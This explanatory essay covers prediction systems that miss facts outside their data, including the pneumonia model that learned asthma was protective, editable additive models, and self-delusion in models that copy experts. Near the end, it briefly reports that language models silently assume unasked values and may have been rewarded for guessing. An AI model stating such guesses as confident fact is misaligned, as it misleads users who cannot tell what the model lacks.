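# AI systems that miss facts outside their data, and how people can supply them

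## What it means for a system to miss a fact

An AI system that predicts, recommends or acts relies on limited information: the data it was trained on, the documents and instructions people gave it, and whatever its tools return while it works. Sometimes the right answer depends on a fact outside that information, such as a treatment a patient has already had or a promise a manager made over lunch. The system's answer can then fit all the information it has and still be wrong. Psychologists were arguing about this problem in the 1940s, over formulas that a clerk could work out by hand. The problem has persisted in automated prediction since then, including in the hospital models of the 1990s and the software agents that write and run code in 2026.

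*Observed features* are all the data, documents, instructions and tool results that the system has about a case when it decides. The *outcome* is what happens, which the system tries to predict or bring about. *Unobserved context* is a fact outside the observed features that would change the right answer. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. When a well-calibrated system gives predictions a 90% probability, nine in ten of them turn out true. A *confident error* is a wrong answer or action that comes with a high stated probability or no sign of doubt.

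*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) models an outcome as Y = f(X, U) + ε, where X is the observed features, U is private information that a human expert may hold, and ε is noise. A doctor who has talked with the patient has some of U, while an algorithm that receives only the chart has X. The expert's share of U is called *side information*.

### A thousand contracts that look alike

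Suppose a company has 1,000 supplier contracts coming up for renewal that look the same on file, with the same size, age and payment history. In the past the company renewed nine in ten contracts like these, so a forecasting system gives each one a 90% chance of renewal. The company then renews 900 of them, so the system's forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

The file doesn't record that in 100 of these cases a purchasing manager has already promised the business to another supplier. The company renews only 20 of those 100, compared with 880 of the other 900. The 90% figure is badly wrong for those 100 contracts, and the system has no way to tell them from the rest.

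Squared error measures the damage. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, with a renewal counted as 1 and a non-renewal as 0. At a forecast of 0.9, each renewal adds an error of 0.01 and each non-renewal adds 0.81. The table shows the total error for the system as it stands and for a system that also has information about the promises.

| | Contracts | Renewals | Forecast without the promise | Squared error | Forecast with the promise | Squared error |
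|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promised elsewhere | 100 | 20 | 90% | 65.0 | 20% | 16.0 |
| Not promised | 900 | 880 | 90% | 25.0 | 97.8% | 19.6 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | | 90.0 | | 35.6 |

Dividing by 1,000 gives a mean squared error of 0.090 without the fact and about 0.036 with it. A tenth of the contracts caused more than 70% of the original error.

Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, sets out the standard argument that a cleverer system could not have done better from the same file. Any rule that uses only the features must give the same forecast p to every case with the same features. If a fraction q of those cases end in renewal, the average squared error is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This error is smallest when p equals q, the group's own renewal rate, where it is q(1 − q). With q at 0.9, the minimum is 0.09, which the system in the example already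 achieves.

More contracts of the same kind would hardly help either. In *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, the sociologists Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) use a well-known method to split expected squared error into two parts. *Learning error* is the gap between the forecast and the true average of the group, and it shrinks as cases accumulate. *Irreducible error* is the spread of outcomes within a group whose members look identical in the data, and more cases do not reduce it. If the system had estimated its 90% from 1,000 past contracts, sampling noise would add roughly 0.00009 to the 0.09. A hundred times as many contracts would remove nearly all of that 0.00009 but leave the 0.09 unchanged. The 0.09 is irreducible only with the current features, and adding a column that records the promise removes more than half the error.

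Hundreds of researchers tried to predict the school grades of American 15-year-olds from 12,942 survey items that a long-running study gathered between each child's birth and age nine. They trained their models on data from 2,121 children. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 is perfect prediction, the best model scored 0.19. To explain this result, Lundberg and fellow sociologists interviewed 40 of the families. They picked many of these families because the best model's predictions for them were far off.

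### Four kinds of missing fact

It helps to sort missing facts by why they are missing, because the remedy differs.

Some missing facts are on record, but nobody passes them to the system. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes an early example. A 1943 study at the University of Minnesota compared counsellors' predictions of freshman grades with those of an equation that used only an aptitude score and the student's high school record. The counsellors also had interview notes, personality and interest tests, and an eight-page form that covered details such as whether the student had a quiet place to study. All of this was on paper but was not included in the equation. In principle, the remedy is to give the system access to such records. But even with the extra information,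 the counsellors only roughly matched the equation for women and did worse for men. A fact missing from the data counts as unobserved context only if it would have changed the answer.

Other facts are known to people but not recorded, such as the manager's promise. Lola, a girl from one of the interviewed families, had a mother who was caught up in dangerous illegal activities. An elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school, and her grandparents lent an address that got her into a better school. The survey did not capture this help, and Lola's grade average was 3.75, above the forecast of 3.04. Data can also record a fact in too little detail. When the survey asked another child, Hennessey, about her mother, she chose "not very close", the lowest answer available. This grouped her with children whose homes were probably much calmer than hers.

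A system can also miss facts that do not exist yet or are not yet in force. The data on a girl called Bella showed a happy childhood but stopped at age nine. Her father died afterwards, and she eventually dropped out of high school. A boy called Charles was forecast to earn a 3.15 but earned a 1.75 in the one term when he attended online school from the basement, next to his video games. Nobody could have told the system about these events at the time of the forecast. A rule that a government has announced for next month is an easier case because people already know about it, even though no past data show its effect.

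The last kind is the most dangerous because the records look complete. Suppose that whenever a supplier is close to bankruptcy, a manager rescues it with an advance payment that isn't recorded in the contract file. The file will then show financially troubled suppliers renewing as often as sound ones. A system trained on it will rate financial trouble as harmless, and if the company stops the advances because of that forecast, the renewals will stop too. The advances hid the danger, much as treatment hid patients' risk in the hospital data used to train a well-known pneumonia model.

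### Predictable places

Nobody can list in advance every fact that a system will miss. The interviewers, who had hindsight and long conversations with the families, found scattered facts, such as a neighbour in one case and a basement in another, rather than a small set of extra questions that would have greatly improved the forecasts. Grove and Meehl had already observed that each such fact may be rare, but the many different rare facts together cover a sizable group of cases.

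It is easier to foresee where facts will be missing than what those facts will be. One can look for places where insiders act on knowledge that leaves no record. In the supplier company, purchasing managers settle things by telephone weeks before anyone updates a file. Their behaviour may also reveal what they know. If a manager has stopped chasing a contract that the system rates at 90%, she may know something that is not in the data. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses this idea formally. When analysts cannot observe a person's private information, they can treat the person's decisions as an approximate summary of it.

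An insider can be worth asking even if she is not a good forecaster. Alur and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is X + U plus noise. The algorithm has access only to X and uses it precisely. The expert sees both X and U, but she considers only whether each is positive or negative, and her predictions include some added noise. The algorithm can be much more accurate than the expert even though she has information about U that it lacks. Comparing their accuracy would not reveal this, which is why there are statistical tests for side information.

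Decisions that depart from the record can also be noise. Alur and colleagues cite a finding that judges gave longer juvenile sentences after unexpected losses by the Louisiana State University football team. An analyst looking only for decisions that the case file could not explain would have flagged many of these sentences.

### The broken leg

The best-known example of a missing fact comes from Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compares how well experts and formulas forecast human behaviour. As Recht retells it, an actuarial table shows that a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will rightly drop the forecast to nearly zero.

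Clinicians liked the broken-leg example because it seemed to justify overruling the formula whenever a patient struck them as special. Meehl thought they found such exceptions far too often. He and Grove reasoned that clinician and formula score the same on cases where they agree, so any difference in accuracy comes from cases where the clinician overrides the formula. If those overrides were right more often than wrong, clinicians would be more accurate overall. In 136 studies that Grove had collected, the formula did clearly better in 64, the two were about equal in 64, and the clinician did better in 8, even though clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the studies. So the overrides, taken together, tended to be mistakes.

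One study that Meehl reviewed in 1954 came closer to testing overrides directly. According to the extracts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, fourteen counsellors interviewed college freshmen for up to an hour each and forecast their grades. When counsellors knew the formula's prediction first, their own forecasts tended to be less accurate than the formula's, though the difference was only of borderline significance.

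Grove and Meehl argue that a real broken leg is different because anyone can check for a hip cast, and everyone knows how it affects a person's ability to go out. A claim like "This applicant has unusual drive" is hard to check, and its effect isn't well known. They also concede a gap in their argument. Some disagreements with the formula involve true broken legs, but in others the clinician only weighed the same facts inconsistently, and the second group may far outnumber the first. In 1996 they knew of no study that had separated the two. They advised keeping the override but setting a high threshold for it.

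The contract example gives a rough sense of how accurate a person's flags must be. Suppose a manager flags certain contracts as promised elsewhere, and her wrong flags fall on ordinary contracts. Switching the prediction for flagged contracts from "renew" to "not renew" improves accuracy only if fewer than half of them end in renewal, which requires her flags to be right a little over 61% of the time. A manager who made the promises herself will easily be that accurate, but one who relies on a feeling about the supplier may not be.

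*The Value of Context* (Iakovlev and Liang, 2024) supports the same conclusion with a theoretical result. An algorithm's inputs are fixed in advance, so if fasting isn't one of them, a patient cannot explain to the algorithm that she is dizzy because she is fasting, though she could tell a doctor. The paper compares a human who sees a few characteristics, chosen for each individual, with an algorithm that sees many, the same ones for everyone. When people cannot tell beforehand which unusual characteristics matter, the average benefit of choosing them for the individual shrinks towards zero as the total number of characteristics grows. Once there are enough characteristics, someone who wants an accurate verdict should prefer the algorithm. Fourteen are enough if the human sees 10% of them and the algorithm sees 90%. The result can fail when people know in advance what a particular fact means,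 as they do with a promise or a hip cast. The model also excludes information that the algorithm cannot get at all.

### When the fact is not on the list

The standard way to model things a system cannot see in planning research is the *partially observable decision problem*. The true state is hidden, and the system receives only clues. It keeps a probability for each possible state, updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule as clues arrive, and picks the action with the best expected result across all the states. That action can be to look for another clue. For a single contract, the states might be "promised elsewhere", at 10%, and "not promised", at 90%. Suppose managers answer emails late in 60% of the promised cases and 20% of the others. One late answer then raises the probability of a promise to 25% and lowers the renewal forecast from 90% to about 78%. This works only if someone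 has included "promised elsewhere" among the possible states. If the only states are "manager busy" and "manager on holiday", the late answer shifts probability between those two, and further clues can make the system more confident in a wrong explanation.

Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, object that most learning methods only refine probabilities over a fixed set of hypotheses. Their example is an agent that prescribes a drug without knowing that a newly discovered genetic trait makes it harmful. Refining the probabilities of its existing hypotheses will not lead the agent to the trait. *MDPs with Unawareness* (2014) gives a more everyday example, a person buying insurance who is unaware of some of the things that could go wrong. One technical answer is to allow for an unlimited number of unnamed hidden states, but Innes and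 Lascarides reply that these states have no meaning attached, so the agent cannot use them to ask an expert a question.

### Three routes for human input

People can get a missing fact into a system in three ways. They can *add a variable*, such as a column in the contract file for promises. This improves every later forecast if managers fill the column in. But as Lundberg and colleagues point out, each new feature multiplies the combinations the system must learn about, so learning error can rise while irreducible error falls. People can also *correct an output*, as when a manager changes the forecast for one contract from 90% to 20%. That fixes a single case, and unless someone records the reason, the system will make the same mistake on the next one. Finally, they can *answer a question*, such as "Has anyone made a commitment about this contract that is not on file?" This works only if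 the question comes up and the person sees why it matters.

The agent that Innes and Lascarides built uses all three. An expert watches it work and, when it does badly enough, tells it that another action would have been better. Later the expert may give the opposite advice in a situation that looks identical to the agent. The contradiction suggests that the agent's model of the world lacks something, so it asks which variable differed between the two occasions. The expert names one, and the agent adds it to the model while keeping much of what it had already learned. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (2018) describes a similar exchange for one-step decisions. In a small test problem, a robot fetching coffee for its owner started out aware of only one of six variables and one of four actions, and still learned the best policy. A more lenient expert let small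 losses pass, so the robot never learned that it could take an umbrella.

This expert knows the whole problem, cooperates fully and never makes a mistake. Real people may fall short of that, and research on *complementarity*, where a person and a system together do better than either alone, shows how much this matters. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) repeats a sensible rule from earlier work that nobody should assume a gain from pairing the two without naming its source, such as access to different information.

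Even when people are right and an AI is wrong, the error may go uncorrected. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), committees of people working without AI help were right where the AI was wrong on 12.7% of 3,957 items. Always knowing which side to believe would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. The practical methods in the study did not consistently capture that gain, and raters who had AI assistance corrected fewer of the model's errors. On some of these items, people may have judged the same material better rather than known a fact the AI lacked, but it is just as hard to know whom to believe in those cases.

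Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, trace part of the trouble to unequal knowledge about how good each side's information is. They show that a decision maker can guarantee an improvement when the two sides' errors are negatively correlated, meaning one tends to be right where the other is wrong. In the supplier company, this would require a manager who knows about the promises and whose mistakes fall mostly on the ordinary contracts that the system already predicts well from the file.

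## A pneumonia model that could not see the treatment

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh tried to build a model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could safely send low-risk patients home. Pneumonia had caused more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987, and treating mild cases at home would save money and be more comfortable for patients.

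One dataset covered 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals with pneumonia, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. Medical experts chose 46 features that seemed relevant to the risk of death, including age, other illnesses, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. None recorded how the hospital then treated the patient.

The project tried several kinds of model, including a program that learned if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives a typical example: if systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict high risk. Rich Caruana, who trained neural networks for the project as a graduate student, recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) that one night the program produced a stranger rule, that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying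 from pneumonia.

He asked the project's doctors about it at the next meeting. They regarded asthma as a serious risk factor for pneumonia patients, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. Hospitals probably admitted asthmatics at once, some directly to intensive care. Asthmatics also pay attention to their breathing and seek help early. Fast, aggressive care worked so well that asthmatics died less often than other pneumonia patients.

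The researchers had foreseen this kind of problem in general terms, though their warnings did not identify which patients a model would endanger. Ambrosino and colleagues cautioned that using data only from hospital patients meant assuming that people who rarely die in hospital would also rarely die at home. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues repeated the warning in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997). They explained that randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would be the ideal way to get clean data, but would be unethical because some severely ill people would end up at home. Both papers list asthma among the recorded features, but neither reports the rule that asthma lowers risk, so that part of the story comes from Caruana's later accounts.

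### How good treatment hides a danger

The asthma rule can be true in the data but dangerous to follow, as this example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 10,000 pneumonia patients arrive. Of these, 1,000 have asthma, but all are otherwise equally ill. Doctors send 90% of the asthmatics to intensive care but only 10% of the others.

| | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, intensive care | 900 | 45 | 5% |
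| Asthma, ordinary care | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| All with asthma | 1,000 | 75 | 7.5% |
| No asthma, intensive care | 900 | 36 | 4% |
| No asthma, ordinary care | 8,100 | 972 | 12% |
| All without asthma | 9,000 | 1,008 | 11.2% |

Asthmatics have a higher death rate than other patients under either kind of care, and under ordinary care it is two and a half times as high. But most asthmatics get the better care, so their overall death rate is 7.5%, compared with 11.2% for everyone else. A model trained on data that records asthma but not treatment can learn only those two overall rates, so it will rate asthmatics as being at lower risk.

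Suppose the hospital uses the model to decide whom to send home. If care at home is no better than ordinary hospital care, about 300 of the 1,000 asthmatics will die instead of 75. The 7.5% forecast was correct only as long as doctors kept sending asthmatics to intensive care.

This is *confounding by treatment*. The recorded death rate combines the danger of the illness with the benefit of the care, and the two can't be separated using the data alone.

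### Why the test data could not reveal the fault

Researchers usually check a model on *held-out* cases, which they set aside before training. The Pittsburgh researchers trained on 9,847 of the 14,199 patients and tested on the other 4,352. This method can detect when a model has only memorised its training cases, but it could not detect the asthma fault, because the test patients came from the same hospitals and had received the same unrecorded treatment.

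A model that correctly forecasts asthmatics' risk without intensive care even scores worse on the test. In the invented hospital, forecasting that true risk of 30% for every asthmatic gives an average squared error of 0.120, while forecasting 7.5% gives about 0.069. Anyone choosing between the two models by test score would pick the one whose forecasts would lead to asthmatics being sent home.

Caruana points out that the 7.5% is the right number for some purposes. An insurer setting premiums and reserves needs to know how many asthmatics will die given the care they will actually get, but a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know what would happen without that care. The model is dangerous if a doctor uses it for that decision, even though it is accurate for the insurer, and nothing in the data shows which of them will use it.

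### The neural network that nobody used on patients

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which combine the features through hundreds or thousands of adjustable weights that nobody can read as a set of rules.

The best-known comparison uses a second dataset of 2,287 patients, some of whom had been treated at home. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) used it to predict a wider range of bad outcomes: death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for problems such as respiratory failure. They measured accuracy by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had a bad outcome than to one who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The best neural network scored 0.86, while logistic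 regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted features, scored 0.77.

That gap probably overstates the network's advantage. Logistic regression had scored 0.83 with half as many training cases, and the researchers suspected that their variable selection had lowered its score in the final run. On the 14,199 hospital patients, the network led by only about 0.02.

The 2005 study also depended heavily on the assumption about home treatment. At one setting, the network would have sent home 394 of the 686 test patients, while doctors actually sent home 280. Only five of the 394 had a bad outcome. But doctors had treated 132 of the 394 in hospital, and nobody knows how those patients would have done at home. The researchers assumed they would have done just as well, and estimated savings of about $1.5 billion a year on that basis. A trial with 1,743 patients gave the assumption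 some support, because giving doctors a model's predictions of death reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. Even so, the assumption could hold for most patients and fail badly for one group.

The project judged the neural networks too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression instead. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that the asthma fault alone would not have ruled the networks out, because the researchers knew of ways to repair it. They were more worried about faults they had not found. For instance, if hospitals also treated pregnant women aggressively, a network might have learned that pregnancy protects against pneumonia, and nobody would have noticed. Logistic regression had the same asthma fault, but a person could find the asthma weight and change it.

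### A model that a doctor can read and redraw

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a model that was both accurate and readable. It is a *generalized additive model* with pairwise terms:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The constant β₀ sets the average risk. Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how many points a single feature adds to or subtracts from the patient's score. Logistic regression allows only straight lines, but these curves can take any shape the data support. Each fᵢⱼ shows the points added or subtracted for a pair of features, and a doctor can view it as a coloured map. The final model had 46 curves for single features and 10 maps for pairs.

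The age curve, for example, subtracts about 0.27 points for patients under 50 and adds about 0.35 at age 86. If the average risk is 10%, an otherwise typical patient would have a risk of about 8% if under 50 and about 14% at 86.

Making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy on these data. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a method that combines many decision trees.

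The asthma graph had only two values, one for patients with asthma and one for those without, and the value for asthma was below zero. A doctor looking through the graphs can see at once that the model treats asthma as protective. She can then delete the asthma graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Each graph averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one does not bias the forecasts overall.

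Caruana advises against removing asthma from the data before training, because the model can then learn part of the same pattern from a related feature, such as wheezing, where it is harder to notice. In the slides for a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana recommends keeping every suspect feature, letting the model become as biased as it can, and editing it afterwards.

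### Other suspicious curves

The graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, since these patients may also get earlier and more aggressive care, but they wanted further investigation before changing the curves. In the 1990s, the rule learner had not produced any rules about chest pain, but Caruana believes the neural network had learned the pattern anyway. If so, a hospital that fixed only the asthma problem would still have used a faulty model.

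Another curve was for blood urea nitrogen, a blood test that can reveal kidney damage, heart failure or internal bleeding. Most patients had a value of zero, which meant the result was normal or nobody had done the test. The model predicted a lower risk for these patients. Caruana and colleagues took this as a sign that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy.

Here the missing fact is the doctor's impression of the patient. This is a *confounder*, an unrecorded cause that influences both what the system sees and the outcome. A patient who looks well is less likely to get the test and less likely to die. The model can therefore use a missing test result as a sign that the doctor may have thought the patient looked well, which helps as long as doctors keep their habits. If the hospital began testing everyone on arrival, no results would be missing and the forecasts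 would lose that information.

The database stored normal heart rates as zero, so the value was zero for 91% of patients and nobody had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. People found this only because the heart rate curve had a strange shape.

### The limits of expert editing

An expert will notice a curve that slopes the wrong way but may miss one that is wrong and still looks reasonable. In the pneumonia model, cancer raises the risk of death, as any doctor would expect. If cancer patients also received unusually good care, their true risk without that care would be higher still, and the graph would not show it. Some details are hard to judge even when people notice them. The age curve jumps at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement or changes in insurance might explain the first jump, and that doctors might treat people over 85 differently, but they could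 not rule out a statistical accident. A model can also be far too large for anyone to examine closely. Their second model, which predicted returns to hospital, had more than 4,000 terms.

Knowing that a curve is wrong also does not tell the expert how to correct it. In the invented hospital, deleting the asthma term would give every patient a risk of 10.8%, still far too low for an asthmatic outside intensive care. Raising that patient's predicted risk from 7.5% to the correct 30% means raising the asthma score by about 1.7 points. Without the treatment column, a doctor has no data for choosing 1.7 over 0.5 or 3.

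The doctors' explanation of the asthma rule may not be complete either. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* describes people with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Those with stable asthma had a 28-day death rate about 35% lower than those without asthma, after adjustment for other differences. All of these patients were critically ill, so better access to intensive care is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Patients having an asthma attack had about four times the odds of dying in intensive care. The pneumonia data had a single yes-or-no column for asthma, which did not separate stable asthma from an attack.

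Another possible explanation is that asthmatics are less ill when they arrive. *Community-Acquired Pneumonia among Patients with COPD in Spain from 2016 to 2019* raises this possibility for women in hospital with pneumonia and chronic obstructive lung disease, among whom those with asthma died less often. This would not make asthma harmless. In *Asthma and treatment with inhaled corticosteroids*, which followed 7,284 people, about 4.4% of those with asthma went to hospital with pneumonia over roughly a decade, compared with 1.4% of the rest. But if hospitals admit asthmatics with milder pneumonia, some of their lower risk of death would remain even if they were sent home, and a doctor who redrew the curve steeply upwards would overcorrect. The case for editing the rule is still strong, because wrongly sending an asthmatic home could be fatal while an unnecessary admission mostly costs money,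 but it is much less clear how large the edit should be.

Tools now make such edits easy. *GAM Changer (2021)* lets experts redraw a model's curves on a screen. Because edits can also make the model worse, every edit is visible and reversible. In 2021, the developers had not yet tested the tool in a user study or worked out when people should edit a model.

Engineers and weather scientists have since taken up the same approach. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions (2026)* adjusts the curves of a model that predicts how far the ground slides sideways in an earthquake, but only for features whose physics people understand. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning (2025)* edits a model that detects the tops of violent storms in satellite images. Engineers can check a redrawn curve against known physics, and weather scientists can check the image.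 Doctors can't check the asthma curve in a similar way because they would have to withhold care from asthmatics, which no hospital will allow.

### Putting the treatment back into the forecast

A more direct remedy is to record the treatment and make two forecasts for each patient. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems (2025)* writes them as E[Y(1) | X] and E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcomes with and without the intervention for someone with features X. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention (2026)* describes a woman with raised blood pressure whose ten-year risk is 12.79% if she takes blood-pressure drugs and 17.25% if she does not. An ordinary model does not separate the two cases and gives her a figure in between.

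This works only if the data contain comparable patients of both kinds. In a 2024 interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana described a hospital that gives a daily baby aspirin to every patient with certain heart conditions. If the staff follow the policy strictly, no amount of data from that hospital will show what happens to such patients without the aspirin.

Even when the data include both treated and untreated patients, doctors had reasons for treating some and not others. *FlatASCEND (2026)*, a model that generates patient records, includes treatments. But it associates insulin with higher blood sugar because doctors give insulin to people whose blood sugar is already high. It also links steroids to more deaths from sepsis, probably because sicker patients receive them.

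*Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in three intensive-care databases. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, severity of illness and vital signs, mechanical ventilation still appeared to increase deaths among the patients who received it. Experts would firmly reject that conclusion, so the researchers treat it as a near-certain sign that the records are missing something important. One candidate is how hard a patient was visibly struggling to breathe.

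They propose a way to find out what is missing without waiting for someone to notice an odd curve. An analyst shows a doctor two patients with the same recorded severity, only one of whom received ventilation, and asks why. This is easier to answer than a request to list every unrecorded cause of death. The severity score can't explain the difference, so the doctor is likely to name something outside the data. The comparison can help even more if the untreated patient looks sicker on paper. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, the treated patient in such a pair will tend to have more of the hidden factor. The most important conditions are that the hidden factor makes treatment more likely and that different hidden signs of illness tend to occur together. So far they have tested the idea only on partly simulated data, using doctors' written notes in place of the doctors themselves.

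Sometimes a treatment decision makes the outcome impossible to observe. Many patients who survive a cardiac arrest remain in a coma, and when doctors withdraw life support, nobody learns whether the patient would have woken up. A model that counts these deaths as failures to recover will largely learn to predict when doctors withdraw support. If doctors then rely on its forecasts, they may withdraw support from more patients like these, and the deaths will make the forecasts look correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes this danger.

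In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 cardiac-arrest patients. For 1,429 of them, a decision to limit treatment or a fatal complication made it impossible to know whether they would have recovered. Three to five experts reviewed each of these cases and estimated the patient's chance of recovery if life support had continued. Some of the models the researchers compared were about equally good at ranking patients with known outcomes but gave very different forecasts for the others, a difference that a standard test would have missed. When the researchers trained their own model to agree more closely with the experts, it generally became less accurate on patients with known outcomes. Nobody can check the experts' estimates against what would have happened, so the researchers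 let the model's users decide how to balance agreement with the experts and accuracy on known outcomes.

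## Models that copy people who knew more

The pneumonia models only predicted patients' outcomes. Other systems learn to act by copying recorded human decisions, and the people who made those decisions often knew things that the records leave out. A system that lacks such a fact sometimes becomes certain when it should be unsure. A game with two boxes shows how this happens.

### The prize and the frog

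*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical model that learns from records of a game with two boxes. One box holds a prize and the other a frog, and each box has the prize in half of the games. Someone tells an expert where the prize is, so the expert always opens the right box. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but leave out what the expert was told.

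The model predicts well as long as it only observes the expert. Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, the model predicts with certainty that the prize is in it, which is correct because this expert opens box 1 only when the prize is there.

Now the model plays in the expert's place, and nobody tells it where the prize is. It follows its own probabilities and picks a box at random. Suppose it picks box 1. If it then processes this choice in the same way as the expert's choices, Bayes' rule gives:

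P(prize in box 1 | box 1 opened) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

The 1 and the 0 are the probabilities that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is there and when it isn't. The model therefore predicts a prize with probability 1 after picking box 1, and would do the same after picking box 2, but it will find a frog half the time.

The right calculation treats the choice as an *intervention*, an action that comes from outside the process that produced the data. Statisticians write this as do(box 1 opened). A random pick lands on box 1 with probability 1/2 wherever the prize is, so the calculation becomes:

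P(prize in box 1 | do(box 1 opened)) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2

The first calculation, which statisticians call *conditioning*, is correct for the expert's choices but wrong for the model's own. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) explains the difference with a lawn sprinkler whose use depends on the season. A farmer who sees the sprinkler running learns something about the season, unless the farmer has just switched it on.

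Ortega and colleagues call the model's mistake a *self-delusion*. The prize's location is a confounder because it affects both the expert's choice and what the opened box contains. The model copies the expert's choices without the information behind them, so it picks a box at random and then treats its pick as evidence of where the prize is.

### Why losing does not help

To see whether experience quickly corrects the model over a longer game, Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The model copies this expert for 20 rounds without knowing which arm is best.

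In three runs, the model conditioned on its own choices, and in two of them it settled on a wrong arm. In one of those two, it pulled the same wrong arm 19 times, although only five of its 20 pulls paid out. In three other runs, it treated its choices as interventions, tried more arms, and settled on the best one every time.

Losing made so little difference because the model treats the expert's choice of arm as evidence, as well as the result. The best arm loses 25% of the time and any other arm 75%, so a losing pull should cut the odds that an arm is the best to a third. But the expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best, so the model also multiplies the odds by six. Each losing pull therefore doubles the odds that the arm is the best.

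### Training with an expert on hand

To fix this, Ortega and colleagues propose a different kind of training, which they call *counterfactual teaching*. At each step the model gives its probabilities for the expert's next action, then picks its own action using them. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, reveals what the right action would have been. Training penalises the model for giving that action a low probability, and the game continues from the action the model took. Over many games the model's own picks have no connection with the hidden fact, so it learns not to draw conclusions from them.

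This requires an expert who can respond to the model's mistakes as they happen. Recordings are not enough, because if the recorded expert pulled arm 1 and the model pulls arm 2, the recording does not show what would have happened next. A second recording that starts with arm 2 does not show this either, because a different arm may have been the best in that game. The difficulty remains even if the recordings contain every possible sequence of moves. In 2021 the researchers described learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

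Someone also has to know what causes what. If a host waited until the player opened a box and then slipped the prize into it, the records would look the same as before, but the model would now be right to predict a prize with certainty. The data alone can't show which of the two happened. Kaddour and colleagues warn that this problem is common because many causal assumptions can't be tested with the available data.

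Self-delusion does little harm when the model's other observations reveal the hidden fact. If the boxes had glass lids, both calculations would give the same answer.

### From boxes to text

A language model learns to predict the next word in a text. It writes by choosing a word from its predictions, adding it to its input and predicting again. People wrote most of the text it learned from, and they often knew more than they wrote down. A doctor looks at a wound before writing that it is healing well, a manager sits through a meeting before writing the minutes, and an engineer reads the log file before blaming a full disk.

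In such text, a specific and confident sentence is good evidence that the writer had grounds for it. A model can produce the same sentence about the wound without any information about the patient. That sentence then becomes part of the model's input, and the model can base later advice on it as if someone had examined the wound.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) makes this argument with the example of a stock trader who relies on private data. A model that copies the trades without the data ends up predicting a profit whatever it does. In a second example, a language model names Maxwell as an author and then uses that claim as input for its next words.

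Anyone can check the result for the boxes and the slot machine with a short calculation, but the case for language models is weaker. Ortega and colleagues support it with a formal argument and an imagined conversation, in which a fast-food assistant keeps saying that cheeseburgers are on the menu after the customer has corrected it. They expect the effect to be small when the input reveals a lot about the hidden facts, and large when the input is ambiguous and the model cannot gather more information. They did not measure how often real models are in the second situation.

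Models behave in ways that fit the theory. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that a model can silently assume a value for something it never asked about, and that an early assumption then affects every later turn of the conversation. Users may not notice, because they rarely know what the model lacks. But a simpler explanation for this behavior could be that developers rewarded the model for guessing.

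### Why guessing pays

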